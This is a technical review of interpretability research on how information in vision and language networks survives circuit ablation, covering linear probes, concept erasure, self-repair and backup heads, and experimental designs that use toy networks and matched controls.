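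They did so for every block. The cosine similarity was higher for the same photograph by 0.555 to 0.595 in one layer of ResNet-18, by 0.397 to 0.422 in a later layer, and by 0.874 to 0.884 in the sixth block of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. This is good evidence against a code made only of fragments, in which one block would reveal little. However, the 16 directions accounted for only 42%, 14% and 49% of the response in these three places, and the rest could be organised differently.

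Agreement between blocks is also different from decoding a concept. In another experiment, Shu gave a small part of the background a weak warm or cool tint and used a linear probe on each block to identify the tint. The four probes were right on 56% to 61% of 442 new images, compared with 50% for guessing, so each block carried a faint signal.

Information present in every block may still have little effect on the network's answer, because later layers can combine the blocks' contributions with opposite signs. Suppose a background change raises a class score by 3 through one block of channels and lowers it by 2 through another. The net effect is 1, and deleting the second block would raise it to 3. A refitted probe is fitted with its own weights, which can make both blocks count in the same direction.

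Shu found a mild version of this in the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of pets. For each image, the channels fall into two groups, those that the classifier weights positively for the predicted class and those that it weights negatively. If a change to the image alters the class score by a through one group and by b through the other, the ratio

R = (a + b)² / (a² + b²)

is below 1 when the two partly cancel and above 1 when they reinforce each other. The average was 0.906 for changes to the background and 1.089 for changes to the animal. Some cancellation occurred in 266 of the 444 images, so it is a tendency and not a rule.

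The same units can even have opposite effects on two decisions. In the tenth block of ViT-B/16, Shu selected two groups of 384 hidden units and weakened each group's response to a background change by 10%. The researcher then measured how strongly the background affected two comparisons, both taken from the same run of the network:

| Group weakened | Effect on "American coot" against "brambling" | Effect on "black swan" against "ruffed grouse" |
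|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

The figures are changes in the size of the background's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a unit of class score. Weakening group A made the background matter more for coot against brambling, so the group had been reducing the background's influence there. For swan against grouse, the group had been increasing it. These average effects are tiny, and only 97 of the 264 images showed both of them. Still, they mean that measuring an ablation on one class cannot establish what a group of units does in general.

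### Spread across image positions

Information can also spread from one part of an image to another. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions and an attention head copies information between tokens, so later activations at one position can depend on image content at another. Deleting the activations at an object's position may therefore leave traces of the object throughout the rest of the layer.

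Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced this process for visual cues that a classifier uses although they are not part of the object, such as the water behind a bird. They paired each image with a copy with the cue removed, and kept only pairs in which the removal clearly lowered the predicted class's score. They ran both images through the network. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the original run's activations at the cue's positions with those from the cue-free run and let the later layers continue.

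Two scores describe each layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's own positions:

locality = difference at the cue's positions / difference at all positions

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes. If s is the class score with the cue, s₀ the score without it and s′ the score after the replacement, then

withdrawability = (s − s′) / (s − s₀)

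For example, if the score is 10 with the cue, 6 without it and 7 after the replacement, withdrawability is 3/4. When withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers, Wang and Lu say the cue has locked in.

They tested two networks on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and on UrbanCars, composite pictures of cars in which both the background and an extra object serve as cues. In most pairs, locality fell before withdrawability did:

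| Network | Images | Pairs in which locality fell first | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | UrbanCars | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% |

There is therefore a range of layers in which the cue has already left traces at other positions but replacing its original positions still undoes most of its effect. A probe on the other positions might detect the cue there, even though those traces have little influence on the answer. (Wang and Lu did not train probes, and a difference in activations need not be one that a linear probe can use.)

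After lock-in, the cue's original positions no longer control the outcome. On Waterbirds, those positions cover everything except the bird, so enough information about the background must already have reached the bird's positions or, in the transformer, the CLS token. An ablation confined to the background would not remove that information.

Lock-in is less surprising in the transformer than in the convolutional network. A standard ViT-B/16 classifies images from the CLS token alone, so replacing patch tokens after the last block cannot change the answer. In Shu's test on 1,024 images, these edits had exactly zero effect. The informative result for ViT-B/16 is how early lock-in happens. ResNet-50 averages all positions before classifying, so every position can still directly affect the output at the end of the network. Its high rate of lock-in is therefore stronger evidence that the cue has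 spread.

### Units that can be read and units that matter

Decoding a class from many subsets of a layer shows that each subset contains information about the class, but not that the network has many alternative ways to reach the same answer. The network's later layers have fixed weights and may rely on just a few of those subsets. Prince and colleagues interpreted their lesions of face-selective units in the same way.

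In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) directly compared linear probing with ablation in AlexNet, using 50 classes. For each class, they sorted the units in every layer into a four-by-four grid of equal-sized groups by selectivity (how much more active a unit is for that class than for others) and average activity over all images. They trained a linear probe on each group, then measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes when they set that group to zero.

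Probes trained on many different groups of units could detect a class accurately. The most accurate probes used either the units that responded most strongly to the class or those that responded much more strongly to everything else. Yet deleting units that responded more strongly to other classes had no effect on recognising the class. Deleting units that were both highly selective for the class and highly active reduced recognition most. In one layer, deleting these units lowered the correct answer's rank by almost 300 places for bookcases. For juncos, a kind of bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places in any layer.

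Hayne and colleagues found a similar mismatch in VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, using eight classes. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, however, several other groups also mattered, so the damage is not always concentrated in one group.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from deleting units by setting them to zero. A unit that responds to everything except zebras is already near zero when the network processes an image of a zebra. Setting it to zero changes almost nothing, even though a probe can use its low activity to recognise zebras. Replacing units with their average activity would be a fairer test, since it would also disturb units whose low activity carries information the network uses.

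A network may use a group of units even if deleting that group has no effect. It may read the same signal from several groups and manage without any one of them, or later components may change their contributions in response to the damage, which researchers call compensation. Hayne and colleagues deleted the groups one at a time, which cannot rule out either possibility.

Safaai and colleagues tested whether neighbouring channels could replace a missing one. They deleted 2,720 channels one at a time from networks trained on CIFAR-100 and measured how much the network's error rose. When a deletion did noticeable damage, they replaced the missing channel with an estimate of its activity, calculated as a weighted sum of eight other channels in its layer. This helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage.

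The eight channels were still intact, so the network already contained much of the necessary information. But its later layers could not fully use it until the researchers put it back in the channel from which those layers normally received it. This is strong evidence that information can be redundant within a layer without being redundant for the network. The experiment removed single channels and measured error over all classes, so the share that neighbouring channels could restore after a whole class circuit is deleted may be quite different.

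## Later layers that recover a deleted concept

A linear probe may fail to detect a concept in the layer where researchers deleted a circuit, then detect it a few layers later. The later layers must have derived the concept from something the deletion left behind in a form the probe couldn't read, because the probe would have detected any spare copies in the damaged layer.

### What a later layer can restore

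Information theory sets a limit on such recoveries. Let Y be the concept's label, H the network's complete activity just after the deletion, and Z its activity at a later layer. The network computes Z from H alone, so

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; H)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. It means that later layers cannot create information about the image. The same holds for classification accuracy: anyone with a good classifier for Z could run the later layers on H and then apply it, so the best possible classifier for H is at least as good.

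However, a linear probe is rarely the best possible classifier. Its accuracy can rise from one layer to the next if the later layer rearranges information into a form the probe can use.

For example, suppose that two units, p and q, are each +1 or −1 at random, and that the label y is their product:

| p | q | y = pq |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

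The average activation is (0, 0) for both labels, so the layer is linearly guarded. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever weights a linear probe uses. Yet p and q together determine the label completely, and a layer with two ordinary hidden units can compute it:

a = max(0, p + q)

b = max(0, −p − q)

y = a + b − 1

When p and q are equal, one hidden unit outputs 2 and the other 0, so the result is +1. When they differ, both hidden units output 0 and the result is −1. A linear probe on a and b is therefore always right. The mutual information with the label is one bit both before and after this layer, so the layer changes only the format of the information.

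If an experimenter deletes p, however, no later layer can recover any information about the label, because the remaining unit q is equally likely to be +1 or −1 for either label.

### How the inputs get past a deleted circuit

In a network with a residual stream, deleting a circuit usually leaves its inputs intact. Suppose the stream contains (p, q, 0), and a circuit reads p and q and writes their product into the third slot, giving (p, q, pq). Deleting the circuit's output restores (p, q, 0). A linear probe that always decoded the product correctly is now useless, but a later block with the two hidden units above can compute the product again.

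The same reasoning applies to any component f that adds its output to the stream. The component computes f(x) from x, so x contains at least as much information about the image as x + f(x) does. (For an attention head, x must include all the tokens.) Replacing f(x) with zero or a fixed average therefore removes no information from the stream as a whole, although it removes a form of that information that may have been easier for later layers or a probe to use.

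Deleting one attention head leaves the inputs of the other heads in its block unchanged. A later head can still read the original patch tokens, the other heads' outputs, or both.

In networks without skip connections, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, later layers have fewer ways to recover a deleted concept. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so later layers can use only the information in the surviving channels.

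Concept erasure edits the stream itself and can destroy information. But linear erasure may leave the concept in a nonlinear form, such as the product of p and q. AION-1 may have made spatial extent readable again in this way. Concept scrubbing is meant to prevent this kind of recovery.

### Recovery in an undamaged network

Later layers can make a concept easier to read even if it was never deleted. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) studied models that connect an image encoder to a language model through an adapter, a small network that converts patch vectors into a form the language model accepts. They trained a separate linear probe at each stage to label every patch with one of 150 classes, such as wall, floor or sky.

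Probe accuracy fell after the adapter, then rose through the language model's layers, sharply in the early ones. With a CLIP encoder, probes on the best language-model layer were more accurate than probes on the encoder's output. The recovery was weaker with DINOv2, which is trained without text. Part of the gain at each patch can come from other patches, because the data-processing inequality limits the information in all the tokens together, not in each token individually.

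To find the source of the gain, Wu and colleagues chose images in which the model confused two classes, such as a ceiling that it partly labelled as sky. They prevented all image tokens from attending to the tokens of one class. Hiding the correctly labelled ceiling tokens made the labels worse, while hiding the tokens wrongly labelled as sky helped the model correct its mistakes sooner. This suggests that attention spreads the correct label from some patches to their neighbours. But the researchers scored these runs with probes from the intact model, so a change in how the model encodes the classes could explain part of the damage.

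If an experimenter deleted a component just before such layers, a probe at the end might recover the concept because these layers perform the same computation on every image. This re-computation doesn't require the layers to respond to the deletion.

Compensation does require a response. If g is a later component, its response to a deletion is

change in g = g(input after deletion) − g(input before deletion)

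The part of g's output that carries the concept is the same in both runs in pure re-computation, but in compensation it changes in a way that offsets some of the loss. A refitted probe on the ablated network alone cannot distinguish the two, because it shows only that the concept is present.

### The Hydra effect in language models

The evidence for compensation comes mainly from language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers deleted these heads, other heads contributed more, and the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one fell by only 5%.

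McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 1,209 prompts to be completed with a fact, such as which sport a person plays. For each attention layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's highest-scoring next word. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score actually fell.

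Removing a layer usually lowered the preferred word's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, because later components changed in response. For middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a contribution of 10 would lower the score by about 3. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and some of the small per-token networks that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less.

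McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate these two responses. An early component outputs x, which normally equals some signal u, and the network's output is y = x + f(x, u). One possible later component does nothing while x is intact but supplies u when x is missing:

f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

The output is then always u. Another always cancels the early component:

f = −x

The output is then always zero. In both cases, deleting x has no effect on the output, but a probe on the output after the deletion could read u only in the first case. The researchers measured word scores and did not determine whether later layers also replace the missing features.

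Some apparent repair involves no later attention head or per-token network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found repair across model sizes and families, although it was incomplete and varied between heads. In one model, repair occurred even after deletions in the last layer, when only normalisation remained before the output. Normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size, so if a deletion shrinks the stream, this step enlarges everything else. That can partly restore a word's score without giving a probe any new information.

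Models don't always compensate for a deleted circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found circuits in four models that determine whether a sentence should continue with a living or a non-living thing. They deleted each circuit and searched the rest of the model again, but found no strong backup.

### Finding backups by deleting twice

A backup component is hard to find in an intact network, because deleting it alone may do no damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for components that become more important after the main circuit is gone. Let S be the main circuit, u another component, and D the size of the change in the model's output when the experimenter deletes u. The score for u is

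growth(u) = D(u, with S deleted) − D(u, with S intact)

A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

A test of the method used the name movers in GPT-2 small. With the three main heads deleted, ranking the other 141 heads by growth identified eight backups known from earlier research with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Deleting other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average AUROC of only 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

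Growth by itself doesn't show that a component changed its behaviour. Suppose that two components each output 1 when a concept is present, and that the network's output is

min(1, first component + second component)

Deleting either one leaves the output at 1 because the two overlap, but deleting both lowers it to 0. Each therefore has a growth score of 1, although neither changes when the other is deleted.

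Gong and colleagues tested whether the backup heads respond to the deletion of the three main heads by freezing the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. Deletion alone lowered the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the backups lowered it by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90. Freezing would have made no difference if the backups merely overlapped with the main heads, so this is strong evidence that later heads change their outputs in response to the deletion and that the change preserves the answer.

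The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In twelve tests on four kinds of circuit, the growth scores usually agreed with the repair that the researchers measured by freezing components, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

### Repair or release

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that the later component was opposing the signal before the deletion. In their account, removing the signal releases this opposition, which looks like a backup switching on.

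Deletion compares only the presence and absence of a signal, so it cannot show whether the response changes abruptly or steadily as the signal varies. The researchers therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, found one or two units in each model that carried more than half of the answer, and set those units to a chosen "dose" λ. At λ = 1, the units have their normal values. At 0, they no longer distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have the values for the opposite answer.

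The contribution of a later component r to the answer roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the strength of the response. For example, if own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. The component responds to the signal in the same way in both cases, even though it seems to switch from opposing the answer to supporting it.

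Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, as the account predicts for components that appear to compensate. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name-moving circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, all with negative slopes.

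*Copy Suppression* (2023) had already described a similar mechanism in GPT-2 small, where a head lowers the score of a word that earlier components are promoting and stops when they stop promoting it. This mechanism accounted for 39% of the repair in one setting, so others must contribute.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight-line relationship between dose and response mainly on one task, and it held only within the normal range of the signal. At doses beyond −1, the response levelled off. Some of Gong and colleagues' results also fit Ahmad and colleagues' account. The known backups were already contributing 0.57 to the correct answer before the deletion, and their contribution grew gradually as the researchers deleted more of the main heads. Later outputs change in both accounts, which differ on whether the deletion starts a new process or reveals one that was already running.

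The distinction matters for decoding because, when a later component only stops opposing the deleted one, there may be nothing left to decode. Suppose an early component writes the label y into the residual stream, and a later component reads y and writes −½y. The network's output is then ½y. Deleting the early component makes both terms zero, so the output falls by only ½y, although the component directly contributed y. By the measure in *The Hydra Effect*, the network has repaired half of the damage, yet no probe can decode the label from the output because the output no longer contains it.

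### Compensation in image encoders

Few researchers have measured compensation in image encoders. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) made the most direct measurement in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, using a twelve-layer vision transformer. They replaced the activity of every hidden unit in layer 9's per-token network with its average and let the later layers respond. The model then classified 52.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

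In a separate test, Gandelsman and colleagues removed only what these units normally contribute to the output through later attention heads. They kept the heads' attention patterns and the rest of the network as in the intact run. Accuracy was only 29.6%, much lower than when the later layers could adjust. The researchers attribute the difference to self-repair.

This is good evidence for compensation in CLIP, but it doesn't identify the later components responsible. Some may act as backups, some may stop opposing the concept, or both may happen. The second test also combines an altered contribution with intact values elsewhere, which the network would never do itself, and this may have caused some of the extra damage. Both accuracies come from comparing CLIP's output with fixed descriptions of the classes, so they don't measure what a refitted probe could decode.

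*Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) suggests that the Hydra effect explains why deleting some attention heads changed a vision transformer's output less than expected. It does not test this by measuring how later heads responded.

### Overlap between blocks in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, looked for compensation by deleting many blocks at once. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the patches in order while updating a running state. The smallest version has six blocks of each type that they could delete. They deleted a block by replacing its output with the average of that output, then measured accuracy on 50,000 photographs.

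Deleting a single block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points on average. Deleting all six of one type did far more damage than the single deletions would suggest:

| Blocks deleted | Sum of the six single losses | Loss when deleted together | Ratio | Ratio for shuffled changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.06 points | 3.90 points | 3.67 | 1.62 |
| Attention | 2.96 points | 20.58 points | 6.96 | 2.52 |

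Across three sizes of the model, the joint losses were 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single losses.

Any large disturbance might have this effect, whatever information the blocks carry. The researchers controlled for this with what they call size-matched nulls. If x is a block's output and x̄ is its average, the deletion adds

Δ = x̄ − x

to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers at the same place but shuffles them among the channels. The disturbance is equally large, but it no longer matches what the block computed.

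Changes from several blocks can also point in similar directions and add up in the stream. To preserve this alignment, Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for all deleted blocks in the same stage of the network. With these controls, the joint losses were only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of the single-block losses. Size and alignment therefore explain some of the excess damage, but most of it depends on what the blocks carry. For single blocks, however, the shuffled changes did almost as much damage as the real deletions.

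Kousar and Zia call the excess damage "compensation". The damage is good evidence that blocks of the same type overlap, but two overlapping components can produce the same result without responding to each other, as in the min(1, first component + second component) example. Showing active repair would require comparing the outputs of later blocks before and after a deletion, or freezing them as Gong and colleagues did. The study also measures accuracy at the model's own final layer, so it does not show whether a refitted probe could still tell the classes apart.

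A similar caution applies to *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, deleting a group of 21 heads changed the answer on some examples, and in 85.5% of those no single deletion was enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was only 35.3%. Each head in the Qwen-VL group may have made only a small contribution. If an answer leads by 3 points and each of five heads adds 1 point to that lead, deleting any one head leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting all five changes it.

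### A language model that makes up for a damaged encoder

Some vision-language models can recover from much heavier damage to their image encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that combine CLIP with a language model could identify parts of objects, such as a cat's tail. A patch that shows only fur is hard to identify without its surroundings, so the researchers prevented the patches covering a part from attending to the rest of the image in CLIP, the language model or both.

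The researchers applied the language model's output weights to each patch's representation and checked how highly the right word ranked. Blocking attention only in the language model made little difference. Blocking it in both CLIP and the language model made the parts much harder to identify. But when they blocked it only in CLIP, the language model's layers recovered most of the loss, especially in the largest model.

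These results show that the language model can use the surrounding patches to replace context that CLIP failed to provide. Takishita and colleagues describe this as the language model compensating when needed. The results would also fit ordinary re-computation, in which the language model gathers the same context on every image, with little visible benefit when CLIP has already supplied it. They measured success with a fixed readout, so a refitted probe might have found even more information in the damaged patches.

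### When deleting later layers improves decoding

Later layers can also make a concept harder to decode. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou, 2026) tested how well a probe could recover depth, the distance to each point in an image, from two models. One was a base model that answers questions about images, and the other was a copy of it trained further to control a robot. Depth became easier to decode in the last layers of the base model but harder in those of the robot model.

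The researchers deleted the outputs of either the attention heads or the per-token networks in three consecutive layers at a time, covering all 36 layers. For each deletion, they trained a new probe, a small nonlinear neural network, to predict a depth map from the final layer. The score is the share of pixels where the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the target, which came from a separate depth-estimation model.

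| Outputs deleted in the last three layers | Base model | Robot model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.752 | 0.506 |
| Per-token networks | 0.767 | 0.584 |
| Attention heads | 0.749 | 0.537 |

Deleting the last per-token networks in the robot model raised its depth-decoding score by 0.078, more than half of the 0.123 that the score had lost over the model's last eight layers. The same deletion had little effect in the base model, which suggests that the robot training made these networks interfere with the depth signal.

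The deletion cannot have added information about the image, because the final layer still depended entirely on what entered the last three layers. The per-token networks in those layers had been destroying some of the depth information or making it harder for the probe to use. A higher score after a deletion therefore does not necessarily indicate repair.

Hackett and colleagues trained only one probe for each condition, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance. The larger gain in the robot model is more convincing because deleting the three preceding per-token networks also raised the score, by 0.050. A new probe can find depth in a different form from the one the intact model used, and the researchers did not test whether the deletion helped the robot act.

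## Experiments that separate the explanations

A refitted probe can show that a concept is still decodable after ablation, but not whether the network uses the remaining information or has compensated for the loss. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by running several tests on the same network in a fixed order.

### The combined design

In the steps below, "behaviour" means the accuracy of the network's own answers.

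1. Delete the circuit and measure behaviour.
2. With the circuit still deleted, train new linear probes at the layer of the cut and at every later layer.
3. Train a nonlinear probe at the cut layer, to look for information that a linear probe would miss.
4. Hold the later components at the outputs they had in the intact run, and measure behaviour again. If it drops, those components had been compensating for the deletion.
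5. Let the later components respond again, erase the concept linearly from the cut layer with a method such as LEACE, and measure behaviour once more.

Every step also needs a matched control.

The experimenter should fit the eraser in step 5 to the ablated activations. The circuit supplies much of the signal in the intact layer, so an eraser fitted there could miss some of what remains after ablation. A new probe should then check whether the erasure worked. In one of Jayabahu's language models, deleting up to eight directions left the secret bit almost fully decodable at layer 24, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00. At layer 32 the score fell to about 0.6, close to the 0.58 that a shuffled-label control could reach. Jayabahu drew no conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour, because a concept that is still readable may still be in use.

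The probe and the edit must also act on the same activations. Jiang points out that a Mamba block returns its output separately from the running sum, which does not yet include it. An experimenter who probes the sum without adding the output reads the residual stream one block too early. The resulting error was 31% of the stream's size in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end.

### Three toy networks

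Three small networks show what each explanation predicts. In each, the label y is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest, and the circuit is a single unit, c = y. Skip connections carry every unit to the output layer, which adds up some of them and outputs the sign of the total, or guesses if the total is zero. Deleting the circuit sets c to zero.

In the spread network, a second unit s agrees with the label on 90% of images, and the answer is the sign of

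2c + s

The intact network is always right because 2c outweighs s. After the deletion, only s is left, so the network and the refitted probe are both 90% accurate. Linear erasure then makes s constant, and the network's accuracy falls to 50%.

In the re-computed network, the other units are p and q, the pair from the previous section whose product is the label. A later block computes g = pq, and the answer is the sign of

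c + g

After the deletion, a linear probe has 50% accuracy at the cut and 100% one layer later, and behavioural accuracy stays at 100%. Linear erasure at the cut has no effect because neither p nor q correlates with the label.

In the unused network, a second unit u agrees with the label on 90% of images, but the output layer gives it no weight, so the network's answer is the sign of c alone. After c is deleted, a probe on u still predicts the label with 90% accuracy, while the network's own accuracy is 50% both before and after erasure.

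None of these networks compensates for the deletion. The re-computed network would compensate if its later block were changed to g = pq − c, because the block would then output zero while the circuit is intact and y once the circuit is deleted.

| Test | Spread | Re-computed | Compensated | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, intact network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour, circuit deleted | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
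| Linear probe at the cut | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Linear probe one layer later | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Nonlinear probe at the cut | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Behaviour, later block held at its intact output | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Behaviour, after linear erasure at the cut | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

All three probe results are the same for the spread and unused networks, so probing cannot tell them apart, but their behaviour differs once the circuit is ablated. The re-computed and compensated networks differ only when the experimenter holds the later block's output at its value in the intact network.

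The order of the deletions also matters. Removing only the second unit from the intact spread network changes nothing, because 2c still determines the answer. The same is true of the unused network, so this deletion alone cannot distinguish the two.

Erasure provides little information about the unused network, because behaviour was already at chance and could not fall further. It is most useful when behaviour survives the deletion, since it then tests whether the remaining linear signal is responsible. In the re-computed network, the experimenter can go on to erase the label one layer later, where probe accuracy is 100%. This removes g, and behaviour falls to 50%.

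### Mixed cases and weak probes

Real networks may combine several of these arrangements. Suppose that the answer is the sign of

4c + s + 2pq

where s again agrees with the label on 90% of images. After the deletion, the probe at the cut reads 90% and behaviour is 100%. Erasing s leaves behaviour at 100%, so s looks unused. But if the experimenter also deletes the later block that computes pq, the network answers with s and is right 90% of the time. Erasing s now reduces behaviour to 50%. The network had two spare routes, and either one could hide the other.

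An unused unit can also interfere with the erasure. Take the spread network, but let s agree with the label on only 80% of images, and add an unused unit u that agrees on 90%, with independent errors. After the deletion, a linear probe reads 90%, because it relies on u, while behaviour is 80%. LEACE then replaces s with approximately

s′ = 0.76s − 0.57u

Since s averages 0.6y and u averages 0.8y, the average of s′ is zero for both labels, and a new linear probe scores 50%. But s′ always has the same sign as s, so the network's accuracy is still 80%. The experimenter might conclude that the network never used the linear signal, although it uses s on every image. A second nonlinear probe, trained after the erasure, would reveal this mistake. The four combinations of s and u still give four different values of s′, so this probe could score 90%.

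A poor replacement value can make a used signal look unused. Suppose that the circuit unit in the original spread network outputs y + 3 instead of y, and that the output layer subtracts 6 to make up for it:

2(y + 3) + s − 6 = 2y + s

Setting the circuit unit to zero leaves s − 6, which is always negative, so behavioural accuracy falls to 50% while a probe on s is still 90% accurate. Replacing the unit with its average of 3 gives the correct behavioural accuracy of 90%. In AION-1, however, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing Head 3's output with its average lowered the R² of the redshift predictions by 0.099, almost twice as much as zeroing it did.

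A weak probe can also make the spread network look like the re-computed one, because both then combine a low probe score with good behaviour. For example, if s is one of several hundred noisy units and the experimenter has few training images, a linear probe might reach only 60% accuracy on the spread network while behavioural accuracy stays at 90%. An eraser fitted to many more images could distinguish the two, because erasure lowers behavioural accuracy in the spread network and leaves it unchanged in the re-computed one.

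Nonlinear probes can also fail for lack of data. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained probes on activations from the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to predict how far away each patch of an indoor scene is. The nonlinear probe had 257 times as many parameters as the linear one, but its average error in the last layer was 1.26 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for the linear probe. A network of that size should be able to match a linear rule or do better, so it had probably overfitted its 675 training images.

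Later layers cannot create information about the image, so if a probe one layer after the cut reaches 100% accuracy, the information must have been somewhere in the layer of the cut. If a nonlinear probe at that layer reaches only 50%, it either did not extract the information or was applied to the wrong tokens.

### Matched controls for each step

Random ablations of the same size can have very different effects. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) silenced attention heads in five versions of CLIP to keep text in an image from misleading the model. Silencing the selected heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points, depending on the version. The paper also silenced twenty random sets of heads, of the same size and from the same late layers, and their effects had a standard deviation of 7 to 17 points. The selected heads beat the best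 random set in every version, but by only 0.2 points in one.

The number of draws limits how strong this evidence can be. If the selected set were no different from a random one, it would beat all n random sets with probability

1 / (n + 1)

When an ablation is compared with random ablations, the smallest possible rank-based p-value is 4.8% with twenty random draws and 9.1% with ten. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) matched its random heads to the suspected ones layer by layer, which makes the comparison fairer, but it drew only ten sets.

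Ablating the same number of components in a control does not correct for a poor replacement value. Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random patch tokens as a control for zeroing the four registers in DINO models. In the small models, this lowered classification accuracy by at most 1 point. The registers still look essential by this control, although replacing them with their averages did no harm.

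Random directions can be too weak a control for erasure, because many directions in a large layer carry little activity. Jiang therefore also deleted random directions whose variance was within 20% of that of the probe's direction. Deleting them removed at most 0.4% of the sequence models' above-chance accuracy. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which random-direction controls varied widely and obscured the effect of erasing a small part of a large layer.

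Fitting the same eraser to shuffled labels gives a more closely matched control. Zhang and colleagues used this control when they erased information from the output of Head 3. They first fitted the eraser to the head's average output over all tokens, but this distorted individual tokens so badly that even the shuffled-label version did more damage than zeroing the whole head. Without the control, they might have attributed the first eraser's damage to the loss of the concept. They then switched to an eraser fitted to individual tokens.

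Erasing a concept can also lower a model's accuracy when there is little evidence that the model represents the concept. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found no circuits that compute a + b or a − b in a small transformer trained on arithmetic, and linear probes decoded both quantities poorly. Yet erasing either one with LEACE lowered the model's accuracy. A quantity with many possible values can take up many dimensions, so the erasure may have removed information about other quantities.

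The step that holds later components at their intact outputs needs a control that holds an equal number of other components. Holding a later component improves behaviour if the component normally passes on the circuit's signal, because this restores the signal, and worsens behaviour if the component compensates for the deletion. In AION-1, Zhang and colleagues zeroed Head 3 and held four later heads at their intact outputs. For the dustiest galaxies, this undid 3% of the damage, while holding four control heads increased the damage by about 4%. The four later heads therefore didn't pass on much of Head 3's signal or compensate much for its loss, although they may have done some of both.

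Testing a second task can show whether a deletion did general damage. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied video encoders that can distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones. Suppressing the local processing of certain attention heads made the encoders much worse at this and at judging the order of events, but barely affected their classification of ordinary photographs. This suggests that the intervention targeted motion processing rather than weakening the network generally.

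### Activation patching as a test of use

Deletion and erasure test use by taking something away. Activation patching instead replaces part of a network's activity on one image with its activity on another. If the answer moves towards the answer for the other image, the replaced activations influence it. For a score such as "two objects" against "one object", the size of the effect is

effect = (patched score − original score) / (other image's score − original score)

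An effect of 1 means the patch moved the answer all the way, and 0 means it did not move it. The withdrawability score that Wang and Lu used for visual cues is a version of this formula.

Barez and colleagues point out that patching, unlike amnesic probing, tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting activations from a corrupted image into a normal run, to test whether the original activations were necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two units can produce the right answer, restoring one of them in a corrupted run recovers the answer, but corrupting one of them in a normal run doesn't change it.

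Jiang found a similar disagreement in a Mamba model fine-tuned to track parity. Patching the residual stream at one late layer restored 97.5% of the difference between the correct and corrupted runs, but deleting any single direction there did not hurt performance.

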